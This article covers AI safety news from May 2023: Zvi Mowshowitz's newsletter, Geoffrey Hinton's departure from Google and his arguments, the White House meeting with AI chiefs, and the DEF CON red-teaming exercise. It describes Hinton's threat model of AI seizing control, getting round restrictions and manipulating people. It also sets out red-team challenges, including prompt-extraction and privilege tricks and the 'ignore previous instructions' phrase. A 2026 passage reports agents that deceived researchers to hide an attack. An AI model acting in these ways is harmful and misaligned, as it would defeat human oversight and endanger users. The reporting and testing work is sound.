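# AI Safety News in Early May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, the White House Meeting and Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #10"

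## The weekly newsletter and the AI debate at the start of May 2023

*AI #10: Code Interpreter and Geoff Hinton* is a long blog post that the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published on 4 May 2023, the tenth in a weekly series on artificial intelligence. The dangers of AI were in the news that week. On 1 May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI, had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the technology's risks. Three days later, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. Mowshowitz had been worried about AI well before either event, and the post records his reactions as the news came in.

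### Zvi Mowshowitz and the weekly posts

Mowshowitz came to AI from outside the field. In *Bet on it*, an interview on the podcast Complex Systems, the host describes Mowshowitz's career in the card game Magic, professional gambling and stock trading, followed by a period of writing publicly about Covid. In *AI #1* (2023), the first post of the series, Mowshowitz called himself an amateur on AI "the same way I am one everywhere else".

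His blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, is free to read on Substack and WordPress. The AI posts also appear on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI since 2009. Mowshowitz now describes the blog as primarily about AI, with additional roundups on housing, education, medicine and games.

Mowshowitz began the weekly posts in late February 2023, shortly after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Within days, users were sharing conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or, in the case of a *New York Times* reporter, declared its love and insisted that the reporter's marriage was unhappy. Mowshowitz had more browser tabs open on the subject than he could deal with, so he turned them into a roundup of twenty sections. He wrote it for people who did not know LessWrong, and left out most technical material and most news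 older than a week. To explain how Microsoft had ended up with such a product, he quoted in full a long answer by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Gwern thought the chatbot was probably a hurried version of GPT-4, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing ran on GPT-4.

The newsletter's format had settled by May. *AI #11* (2023), from the week after the Hinton news, has thirty entries in its table of contents. It starts with "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" ("mundane utility" is Mowshowitz's phrase for everyday usefulness), then moves on to new products, images and jobs. Regulation comes about halfway down. Two matching headings near the end cover people who are worried about AI killing everyone and people who are not, and the issue ends with jokes. Many of the headings recur from week to week. "They Took Our Jobs" goes back to the first post,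 and *AI #153* (2026) still opens with mundane utility.

Each heading has short items under it, some only a line long, such as the news that the burger chain Wendy's will have chatbots take drive-through orders. In the longer items, Mowshowitz quotes other people's posts and argues with them. One item in *AI #11* discusses an experiment that paired 1,574 people who disagreed about gun control in online chat rooms, where a language model suggested politer wordings before they sent their messages. The conversations became less divisive, but nobody's policy views changed. Others on Twitter had praised the result. Mowshowitz asked what politeness is for if it changes no minds, and why anyone would stay polite without that reward.

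Readers get a lot of material quickly this way, but it is less reliable. Mowshowitz says on the blog that he cannot check every fact and often corrects posts after publication. He also trims and tidies quotations, usually without marking the changes, so readers who need the exact words have to check the original. Much of the product news is also second-hand. Code Interpreter, the first item in the title of *AI #10*, was a ChatGPT feature in limited testing that wrote and ran Python code on files the user uploaded. A week after that post, Mowshowitz passed on more praise for it but noted that he could not judge it himself because OpenAI had not yet given him access.

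*AI #10* went up on LessWrong at 14:00 on 4 May, apparently in UTC. That was 10 a.m. in Washington, an hour and three quarters before the White House meeting began, so the post as first published could not report what happened there. LessWrong estimates its reading time at 78 minutes. The post has seven comments and 80 points, the site's tally of readers' votes. An eleven-minute collection of Hinton's recent remarks, which the LessWrong writer Kaj Sotala posted later the same day, has 143 points, and a bare link to the news of Hinton's departure has 98. The votes are a poor guide to the newsletter's total audience because they leave out everyone who read it on Substack or WordPress.

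### Language models, existential risk and present harms

Most of the week's argument was about large language models, which are AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. During training, software compares the model's prediction with the real text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely next time. The finished model answers a question by producing one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Companies usually add a stage in which people rate the model's answers, and they use the ratings to train it to be a helpful assistant. Gwern suspected that Microsoft had skipped this stage with Bing. Developers do not write the resulting behaviour by hand, and in 2023 nobody could look at the numbers and explain in any detail why a model had given a particular answer.

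Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People concerned about this risk mostly worry about future systems that would be better than humans at planning, research and persuasion. If such a system pursued goals its makers had not intended, the makers might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, false information and lost jobs. In one example from that week, Hollywood film and television writers went on strike on 2 May, chiefly over pay from streaming but also over AI. Mowshowitz quoted a consultant, Amy Webb, who said that senior people in the industry had asked how quickly an AI system could write scripts if there was a strike.

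People can worry about both, but the remedies differ, so the two concerns compete for lawmakers' attention. Testing hiring software for discrimination does little to stop a future system from escaping control, and halting the training of bigger models leaves today's products on the market.

### From GPT-4 to the pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, seven weeks before *AI #10*. It was the strongest model the public could use, and the speed of the improvement unsettled people who had expected such progress to take years. Bryan Caplan, an economist, had given ChatGPT one of his exams that winter and graded it a D. He then bet that no AI would reliably get As on such exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A within about three months of the bet.

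GPT-4 did worse on other tests. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gave it simple planning puzzles about stacking blocks, and it solved roughly 30% of them. When he replaced the familiar names with misleading ones but kept the logic the same, it solved about 3%. Kambhampati took this as a sign that the model was matching patterns from its training text. He may well be right, but people also do worse on puzzles with scrambled labels, and without a human score on the scrambled version it is hard to tell how strongly the drop supports his view.

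Two weeks after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter dated 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and added: "That point is now." The letter said that the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose it if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly.

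The open letter demanded less than some of the coverage suggested. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, published on 31 March 2023, that it was not calling for a general ban on AI research or the withdrawal of products already on sale.

The Decoder, an AI news site, named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the researchers Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the signatories. Another was Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. Hinton, still at Google, did not sign.

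Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign either, because he thought the letter too weak. He leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked on the problem of controlling advanced AI since 2001. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an article for *Time*, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that six months would be better than nothing but said the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". He argued that engineers normally learn from failures, but a failure with an AI much more capable than people would leave nobody to learn from it. Getting something this hard right on the first critical try would take far more care than the field was showing, and he saw no plan for reaching that standard in any reasonable time. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

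The letter's signatories expected laboratories and outside experts to use the six months to agree on shared safety rules. But Yudkowsky argued in his article that the necessary science did not yet exist and that six months was too short to develop it.

A reader commenting on *AI #1* also argued against any delay at all, on the grounds that if advanced AI turns out to be controllable and can cure the diseases of old age, everyone who dies of those diseases during a delay would otherwise have been saved. Another reader answered that delay saves lives on balance if the probability that people cannot control the AI is above some threshold, and loses lives if it is lower. This seems the right way to frame the question, but it doesn't settle it by itself, since the participants' estimates of that probability were very far apart.

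No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter, but in mid-April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not then training GPT-5 and was busy doing more with GPT-4.

### How aware the public was

Nine minutes after *AI #10* appeared on LessWrong, Otto Barten posted new survey results there from the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation he runs to raise awareness of existential risks. In April 2023 the Observatory had recruited 350 US adults, in seven groups of fifty, through Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys. Participants listed three events that might cause human extinction within a century. Each group then read or watched one news item about AI and answered again.

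Before seeing anything, 12.3% of them (about 43 people) named AI in April, up from 6.9% in December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT. Barten's post gives the increase as 178%, but it is 78%. At least 80% of every group had heard of ChatGPT, so far more people knew of the chatbot than connected AI with extinction.

The news items did change participants' answers. After an article from *The Economist*, 52% of the group showed higher awareness, compared with 48% after Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Yudkowsky's article also produced the largest rise in the average probability that participants gave to extinction, 11 percentage points. Another *Time* essay, by Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4 points.

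One of the seven items, a Fox News article from March, was about Hinton's remark that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable". It did poorly. About 30% of its readers showed higher awareness, and the average probability rose by about 4 points. The Observatory attributes this to trust, since only 55% of that group trusted Fox News to some degree, against more than 80% for the outlets that did best. That may be right, but the groups were small (30% and 48% of fifty people are 15 and 24 people), and nobody tested the same Hinton story under another outlet's name. The Observatory also asked its questions straight after the reading, so the results don't show whether any of the effect lasted.

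Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults in the same month and weighted the answers to match the population. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Although some 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. People evidently did not need to fear extinction much to support a pause, so that support was probably widespread but not very strongly held.

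The Existential Risk Observatory has continued its survey. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* puts awareness at 15% in April 2024, only three points higher than before the Hinton news. Awareness then rose to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Barten warns there that the method is rough and that the latest figure means little on its own.

### Timeline, 1 to 4 May 2023

Times are in UTC.

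- **1 May:** *The New York Times* reports that Hinton has left Google.
- **1 May, 21:03:** A link to the news appears on LessWrong.
- **2 May:** Film and television writers in the United States go on strike, with AI among the points in dispute.
- **2 May:** A White House official says that Harris will meet the heads of four AI companies that Thursday.
- **3 May:** Hinton speaks about the dangers of AI at a conference of the magazine *MIT Technology Review*.
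- **4 May, 14:00:** Mowshowitz posts *AI #10* on LessWrong.
- **4 May, 14:09:** Barten posts the survey results.
- **4 May, 15:45 (11:45 in Washington):** The White House meeting begins.
- **4 May, 18:23:** A link to a leaked memo, in which a Google employee argues that open-source AI will overtake both Google and OpenAI, appears on LessWrong.

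## Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and warns about AI

Hinton helped popularise backpropagation, the procedure neural networks use to learn from their errors. In 2012, he and two students at the University of Toronto built an image-recognition network that changed the direction of the field. He later shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, so nobody could easily attribute his fear of AI to ignorance of how it works.

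### The resignation and the interviews

Hinton told Google in April that he was resigning. He was 75 and had worked there for a decade, since the company paid $44 million for a start-up that he and the two students had founded. On Thursday 27 April he spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, and would not say what they had discussed. He also gave a long interview that week to Cade Metz of *The New York Times*, in his dining room in Toronto. In Metz's article, which appeared on Monday 1 May, Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

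Metz also wrote that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit. Hinton thought this implied that he had left to criticise Google, and he objected on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had "acted very responsibly".

The Times article does contain some criticism of Google. Hinton said it had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, but thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot had since drawn it into a race. He seems to have blamed the competition more than the company. He told *The Guardian* that Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but that it was legally obliged to serve its shareholders (Royle, 2023, *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*).

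Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, responded for the company without addressing any of Hinton's arguments. According to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT, Dean praised Hinton's "foundational breakthroughs" and said Google remained committed to a responsible approach and was learning to understand emerging risks while "innovating boldly".

Hinton gave more interviews on 2 May, to the BBC, CNN and *MIT Technology Review*. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he gave his age as another reason for leaving. On 3 May he spoke by video from his home at EmTech Digital, *MIT Technology Review*'s conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and explained his argument at length.

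### How a smaller network could know more

Hinton had spent fifty years trying to make computers learn a little as the brain does, and had long assumed that the brain was better at it. He changed his mind partly because of how the brain compares in size with language models. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion connections between them. A person's knowledge lies largely in the strengths of those connections, which correspond to a language model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reported that, by Hinton's figures, the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion connections and "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any one person.

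On these figures, the brain has 100 to 200 times as many connections as the model. If the model has a hundredth as many connections as the brain but stores, say, 200 times as much knowledge, it stores 20,000 times as much per connection. Hinton suggested that the model might have a much better learning algorithm than the brain.

The calculation is rough because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. The best public estimate since then is 1.8 trillion connections, which would still leave the brain with more than fifty times as many. A more serious problem is that GPT-4 had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It may know more because it trained on more, and a person who learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that text is arguably the better learner. Hinton responded by comparing people with a model that has finished its training. He argued that such a model can pick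 up new things quickly, much as a trained physicist absorbs a new finding faster than a school student would. That is a good point about what the finished model can do, but it doesn't show that the training was efficient.

Hinton did not think GPT-4 was more intelligent than people overall. He told the BBC that it had far more general knowledge than a person but was worse at reasoning, which was so far limited to simple steps.

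### What copies can share

Engineers can load the same weights onto many computers and get the same model on each. They can give each copy different material to learn from, work out how its weights should change, average the changes across copies and apply the result to all of them. Each copy then benefits from material that only the others have seen. Nobody can do this with brains, because no two have the same wiring, and the strength of a connection in one person's head would be meaningless in another's. People have to put what they know into words instead. At the conference, Hinton gave the example of teaching someone else quantum mechanics, a long and painful process, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

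Hinton asked the BBC's audience to imagine 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. At the conference he imagined a doctor who had seen 100 million patients and so noticed trends that a doctor with a thousand patients would miss. Both examples would fit 10,000 copies of an AI that had each seen 10,000 patients, for a total of 100 million. Each copy would have seen only ten times as many patients as the ordinary doctor, but it could draw on 100,000 times as many. Ten thousand human doctors could also see 100 million patients between them, but each would know only their own 10,000 and whatever the others had written up.

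This kind of pooling happens during training. The copies of ChatGPT that the public used in 2023 had fixed weights, so new information that a user gave to one copy did not reach the others. Ten thousand copies also don't learn ten thousand times as fast as one, since much of what they learn is the same. But pooling helps to explain how a model can get through so much text, and Hinton told the BBC that this was how chatbots came to know so much more than any one person. If so, there is less need to suppose that they have a better learning algorithm.

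### Control as a subgoal

Hinton also considered the goals of AI systems, since knowledge alone does not make a system dangerous. To carry out a complicated task, a system has to divide it into subgoals. Hinton expected that someone would eventually give AI systems the ability to set these subgoals themselves, and Brown notes that Hinton thought some versions of the technology could already do it.

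Some subgoals help with almost any task. Hinton's main example was getting more control. He told *MIT Technology Review* that getting more energy was another, and that a machine might reroute electricity to its own chips to do so. It might also make more copies of itself. A machine could seek control because control would help with its task, without hating people or fearing death.

Hinton doubted that people could stop an AI system much more intelligent than they were. In a CNN interview, reported in Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, he said that such a system would know how to program and so would find ways around restrictions. It would also have learned how to manipulate people by reading Machiavelli and every novel ever written. Keeping it away from machinery or the internet would not be enough, because it could talk someone into acting for it. He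 knew of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, and he told *The Guardian* to imagine a gap like the one between people and frogs.

He had said much the same to a journalist in 2015, citing a baby's control over its mother as the exception. He had therefore been pessimistic about control for years by 2023, but he now expected the problem to arrive sooner.

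The argument is probably weakest where it moves from "control would be useful" to "the system will take it". Developers might train a system not to seek control, or to give it up when told to. Hinton did not claim that this was impossible, but he complained that nobody yet had a way to ensure that machines more intelligent than people would act for people's benefit.

Hinton also warned that people could use such systems to do harm on purpose, such as by swaying elections or fighting wars. He said that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build hyper-intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians. He told the BBC that if Putin let robots create their own subgoals, one of those subgoals might be to gain more power, and Putin could then lose control of them. Hinton had long disliked military AI, and in the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money.

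Hinton's immediate worries, he told Metz, were that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person could no longer tell what was true, and that chatbots might replace paralegals, personal assistants and translators.

### How soon

Hinton told Metz that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. In a March television interview, partly transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he had put his old estimate for general-purpose AI at 20 to 50 years and his new one at 20 years or less, and he would not completely rule out five. On 3 May, he answered a question on Twitter with a range of 5 to 20 years "but without much confidence".

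That means between 2028 and 2043. The two versions of the old estimate differ slightly, perhaps because "general-purpose" and "smarter than people" are different thresholds, but either way he had brought the date forward by decades. His evidence was mostly the recent rate of progress. He asked Metz to compare the AI of five years earlier with that of 2023 and assume a similar change again, though progress could have slowed instead. Hinton said on Twitter that he could be totally wrong, and that this uncertainty was a reason to worry now.

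### What Hinton wanted done

Hinton had no plan to offer. He told *The Guardian* that one can at least tell people to stop burning carbon to address climate change, but he saw no equally simple remedy for AI. He wanted people to take the danger seriously and the best scientists to work together on controlling AI.

He was less consistent about whether development should stop in the meantime. He told Metz that scientists should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. On 2 May he told the BBC that AI would bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term, "so I don't think we should stop developing this stuff". At the conference he said that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, because companies and countries compete. The first and third remarks are compatible if the first describes what he wanted and the third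 what he expected, but the BBC remark is harder to reconcile with them.

Metz linked Hinton's refusal to sign the pause letter to his reluctance to criticise companies while he worked for one. After leaving Google, Hinton said on CNN that he had not signed because people in China would carry on if people in America stopped. The letter was addressed to all laboratories, not only American ones, so he must have doubted that those in China would comply.

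Hinton believed that only global rules could end the race, but that they might be impossible because nobody can tell whether a company or country is working on AI in secret. For AI weapons, he suggested a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hamilton pointed out that, despite the convention, investigators found that Syria had likely carried out chlorine and sarin attacks in 2017 and 2018. Hinton's one hopeful point was that all countries had a reason to cooperate against a machine takeover, since it would be bad for all of them. This seems right about loss of control, but much less so about robot soldiers, which give an advantage to whoever builds them.

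On 30 May he did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the more than 350 other signatories. The statement included no demand to stop any work, so Hinton could sign it and still think a pause unrealistic.

### Objections and replies

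LeCun, who then worked at Meta, did not share the alarm of his two fellow prizewinners. When a *New Statesman* journalist asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his own position, Hinton replied that LeCun "thinks its rubbish", in an exchange quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023). Hinton thought they disagreed about understanding. He believed that ChatGPT understands much of what it writes, while LeCun held that a system has to act on the physical world to understand it. Hinton objected that this requirement would count against astrophysicists, who cannot act on black holes.

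The reply succeeds against a strict version of LeCun's view. But astrophysicists handled many ordinary objects before they studied black holes, and LeCun could say that their understanding starts with that experience. It is also unclear how much the word "understanding" matters here, since a program that writes persuasive text and working code could do harm without understanding anything in LeCun's sense.

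Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind ChatGPT, was blunter. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, quoted him calling such fears "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. He thought talk of models getting hold of nuclear weapons was harming practical policy work. He ran Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested. Gomez's objection is reasonable for the models of 2023, but Hinton was mainly talking about later ones.

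Other critics thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. Some accounts of the dispute include Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office until February, but the remarks O'Brien and Grantham-Philips quoted that week came from an April interview and were not about Hinton. In them, she welcomed the chance for a wider public conversation about a "non-exploitative future" with technology. In the same article, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute came closer to the critics' objection when she asked whose needs came first in discussions of risk.

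The sharpest criticism came from people who had left Google after disputes. Timnit Gebru co-led its ethical AI team until 2020, when she lost her job in a conflict over a paper on the harms of large language models, though Google gives a different account of her departure. By late May 2023 she was calling for urgent regulation and, according to Fortune (2023), comparing the AI boom to a gold rush. Her former colleague Margaret Mitchell told O'Brien that Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate language and non-consensual pornography to worry about more distant risks. She was also upset that he had not used his position of power to speak up for Gebru.

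Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made both complaints in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had organised protests at Google against a military contract, and says Google forced her out, which Google denies. She had not seen Hinton at any of the rallies. Hinton had said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, and Whittaker answered that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them. She also thinks fear of a machine takeover distracts people from the handful of corporations that decide what AI does and whom it serves.

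Hinton replied in an interview with PBS that many other people already talked about bias, discrimination, fake news and lost jobs, and that he wanted to talk about a different risk. People who had helped draft the extinction statement also rejected the charge of distraction in *Time*. They had a fair case about Hinton, who had begun with false information and jobs in his interview with Metz. But in his reply he did not address the complaint about his silence. He had told *MIT Technology Review* that he could not talk freely about safety while Google paid him. If a man of his standing felt unable to speak freely, Whittaker was probably right that junior employees needed support from people like him.

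Some readers doubted that Hinton held these views and suspected the Times of slanting the interview to suit an anti-technology agenda. His public correction probably encouraged them, but it concerned his reason for leaving, not his fears. Sotala (2023), in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, responded by quoting the Times alongside *MIT Technology Review* and CNN. The CNN interview is the best evidence because Hinton himself explained to viewers how a more intelligent system could manipulate people. Hinton did criticize other coverage, calling a headline from the Canadian broadcaster CBC dishonest because it added to his warning a journalist's remark that there was money to be made in the meantime.

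Hinton's record as a forecaster was a better reason for doubt. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Seven years later, hospitals still badly needed radiologists. His defenders pointed out that software had matched or beaten the average radiologist on many image-reading tasks, and that he had been wrong about the rest of the job, which includes carrying out procedures guided by scans. That makes his forecast partly right, but following his advice would still have made a shortage of radiologists worse. His record is a reason to give less weight to the dates he predicts, though he was at least much less sure of them in 2023.

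### Hinton in autumn 2026

Hinton has since become more definite about policy. On 16 September 2026 he addressed a closed briefing for US senators, and he told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported that he wanted independent evaluators to test AI models and compared regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. By then he could also point to a July attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the agents had worked together and deceived researchers to hide what they were doing. On 13 October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record failures. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia,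 had said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his figure of a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity was not grounded in science. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That is a good answer to anyone who wants certainty before acting, but it assumes the 10% figure that Huang disputed.

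## The White House meeting with AI company chiefs on 4 May 2023

Three days after the news about Hinton broke, Kamala Harris met four chief executives in the Roosevelt Room of the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic, so the four companies were effectively two rival alliances.

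### What the two sides discussed

The White House published a short account of the meeting afterwards, which lists the four executives and ten officials. The officials included Harris, commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, national security adviser Jake Sullivan, the president's economic adviser, Lael Brainard, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office. President Biden is not on the list, but he dropped by briefly. According to AP's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023), he told the executives, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger."

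Reporters had to stay outside, so most of what the public knows about the discussion comes from the White House. One of the three subjects was transparency. Officials wanted the companies to be more open about their systems with policymakers and the public, which would have been a change for OpenAI, since it kept GPT-4's training data secret. In O'Brien and Boak's *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google* (2023), Margaret Mitchell, then at the AI company Hugging Face, doubted that OpenAI could describe all of that data in useful detail even if it tried. She said that technology companies don't usually keep such records, and that a company that fears liability for something in its data has little reason to start.

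They also talked about how to check that AI systems are safe, secure and effective, and about protecting them from attackers. Such protection matters because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Government cybersecurity experts were already helping the leading companies protect their models and networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) from that morning.

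Both sides agreed that safeguards needed more work, and the executives committed to further talks with the administration. The White House reported no deadline or more specific promise.

Harris was a little firmer afterwards in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023). She said that the private sector had "an ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to ensure that its products were safe and secure, and that every company had to obey existing law. She recalled her work against online scams and harassment as attorney general of California, and the Senate's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. She also said that she and Biden would advance "potential new regulations" and support new legislation, but did not say what the regulations might require. The reference to existing law was more concrete, because four federal enforcement agencies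 had announced the week before that they would use their current powers against discrimination and other harm involving AI.

### The risks that officials named

The White House's account of the 4 May meeting lists risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Harris named mostly the same risks but left out jobs. Neither extinction nor loss of human control appears in any of the documents from that day.

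The evening before the meeting, an unnamed senior official told reporters by phone that it would be about the risks of "current and near-term AI development". According to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), the official's examples included self-driving vehicles, cyberattacks, bias in housing and hiring decisions, real-time surveillance, deepfakes and the automation of jobs that people had thought immune.

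The official looked further ahead once, saying that work on present harms would lay the basis for handling the much more powerful technologies likely to come. This seems right about testing and security, which a government would need for both. It is less convincing about hiring bias, because an agency could become very good at finding it and still not know how to control a system more capable than its own staff.

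The fact sheet refers to national security concerns in "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and safety". In the Center for a New American Security's *New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), Tim Fist, then a fellow at the Washington think tank, took the separate mention of safety as a reference to the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. One word is weak evidence for that reading, especially as the administration also used "safety" for self-driving cars.

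Someone may have raised extinction during the closed meeting. Altman and Amodei both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk less than four weeks later, so at least two attendees took the possibility seriously.

### Who was not there

Mark Zuckerberg was the most obvious absentee. He had said "A.I." more than 20 times in his opening presentation on Meta's earnings call the week before. Mollman (2023), in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited*, reported that an official told CNN the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side".

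The first half of that explanation is better than the second. Anthropic did not open a public website for its chatbot, Claude, until July, whereas billions of people used Meta's products. But Fist pointed out that the four invited companies had built most of the largest state-of-the-art systems of the previous two years, at a time when a new one cost around $100 million. Meta was behind on that measure, and Reuters reported that its executives had discussed in 2022 how late the company had been to adopt suitable hardware.

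Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #11*, probably mistakenly, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had attended. The official list includes only Pichai from Google. The list also omits Biden, but the White House reported his visit separately and did not mention Hassabis anywhere.

### Seven research institutes

The White House let reporters publish its three new measures from 5 a.m., almost seven hours before the meeting began, so the executives did not negotiate the measures there. However, all four companies had already agreed to take part in one of them.

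The largest sum was $140 million for seven National AI Research Institutes, which are groups of universities working on a shared theme. The money came through the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, with contributions from other agencies and IBM. The University of Maryland leads an institute on trustworthy AI, which focuses on ethics, human rights and the participation of marginalised communities. Two of the others work on education, and the remaining four work on cybersecurity, farming and forestry, the links between AI and neuroscience, and decisions in emergencies. None of the seven focuses mainly on controlling very capable AI. The institutes were described as new, but the NSF had already announced one of the education institutes in January.

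TRAILS's *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* explained that each institute could receive up to $20 million over five years. For all seven, that is up to $28 million a year, under 1% of the $3.2 billion the federal government spent on AI in 2022. Josh Wallin of CNAS said the money might be "a drop in the bucket" but thought the institutes could help researchers coordinate.

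The seven brought the network to 25 institutes. Funding continued under President Trump, and in July 2025 the NSF announced another $100 million, with Capital One and Intel, for five institutes and a central hub. Some of that money renewed institutes from 2020. By mid-2026 there were roughly 29 institutes, according to Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants, but the NSF had no open competition for new ones.

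### Hackers test the chatbots

The second measure was a public red-teaming exercise, in which people test a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI agreed to open their models to this testing in August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. Cohere and Meta, whose chief executive was not at the meeting, joined later.

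The organisers set 21 challenges. In one, participants had to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. In another, the model played a company's systems administrator, and participants had to talk it into giving them administrator rights. In others, they had to get the model to do arithmetic wrong, invent an ocean or mountain range, or claim that some group of people is worth less than others. Each participant had 50 minutes on one of 156 laptops, with the challenges in random order. Anyone who thought they had succeeded could submit the conversation for grading.

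Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* gives the organisers' totals for the two and a half days: 2,244 people, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages with eight models. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that participants submitted 6,384 conversations and judges accepted 2,702 of them, or 42%. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, which would be correct if the judges had left about 430 submissions ungraded.

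Success varied a great deal by challenge. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots’ weaknesses* reported these shares of submissions that judges accepted:

| Challenge | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Bad arithmetic | 76% |
| Invented geography | 61% |
| False statements about US law | 45% |
| Inconsistent treatment of majority and minority groups | 40% |
| Claiming that some people are less valuable | 24% |
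| Excusing human rights violations | 20% |

People submitted only the conversations they believed had worked, so these figures do not mean that the models got three-quarters of sums wrong. Across all challenges, judges accepted fewer than one conversation in six.

The most useful finding was that asking a chatbot a question with a false assumption in it worked much better than telling it to ignore its previous instructions, a trick well known at the time, which failed in all 580 attempts. One participant asked how Qatar being the biggest producer of iron affected the world economy, and the chatbot replied that the country had large reserves of high-quality ore. Qatar is not a significant producer of iron. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design of the challenges, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots confirming users'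 false beliefs.

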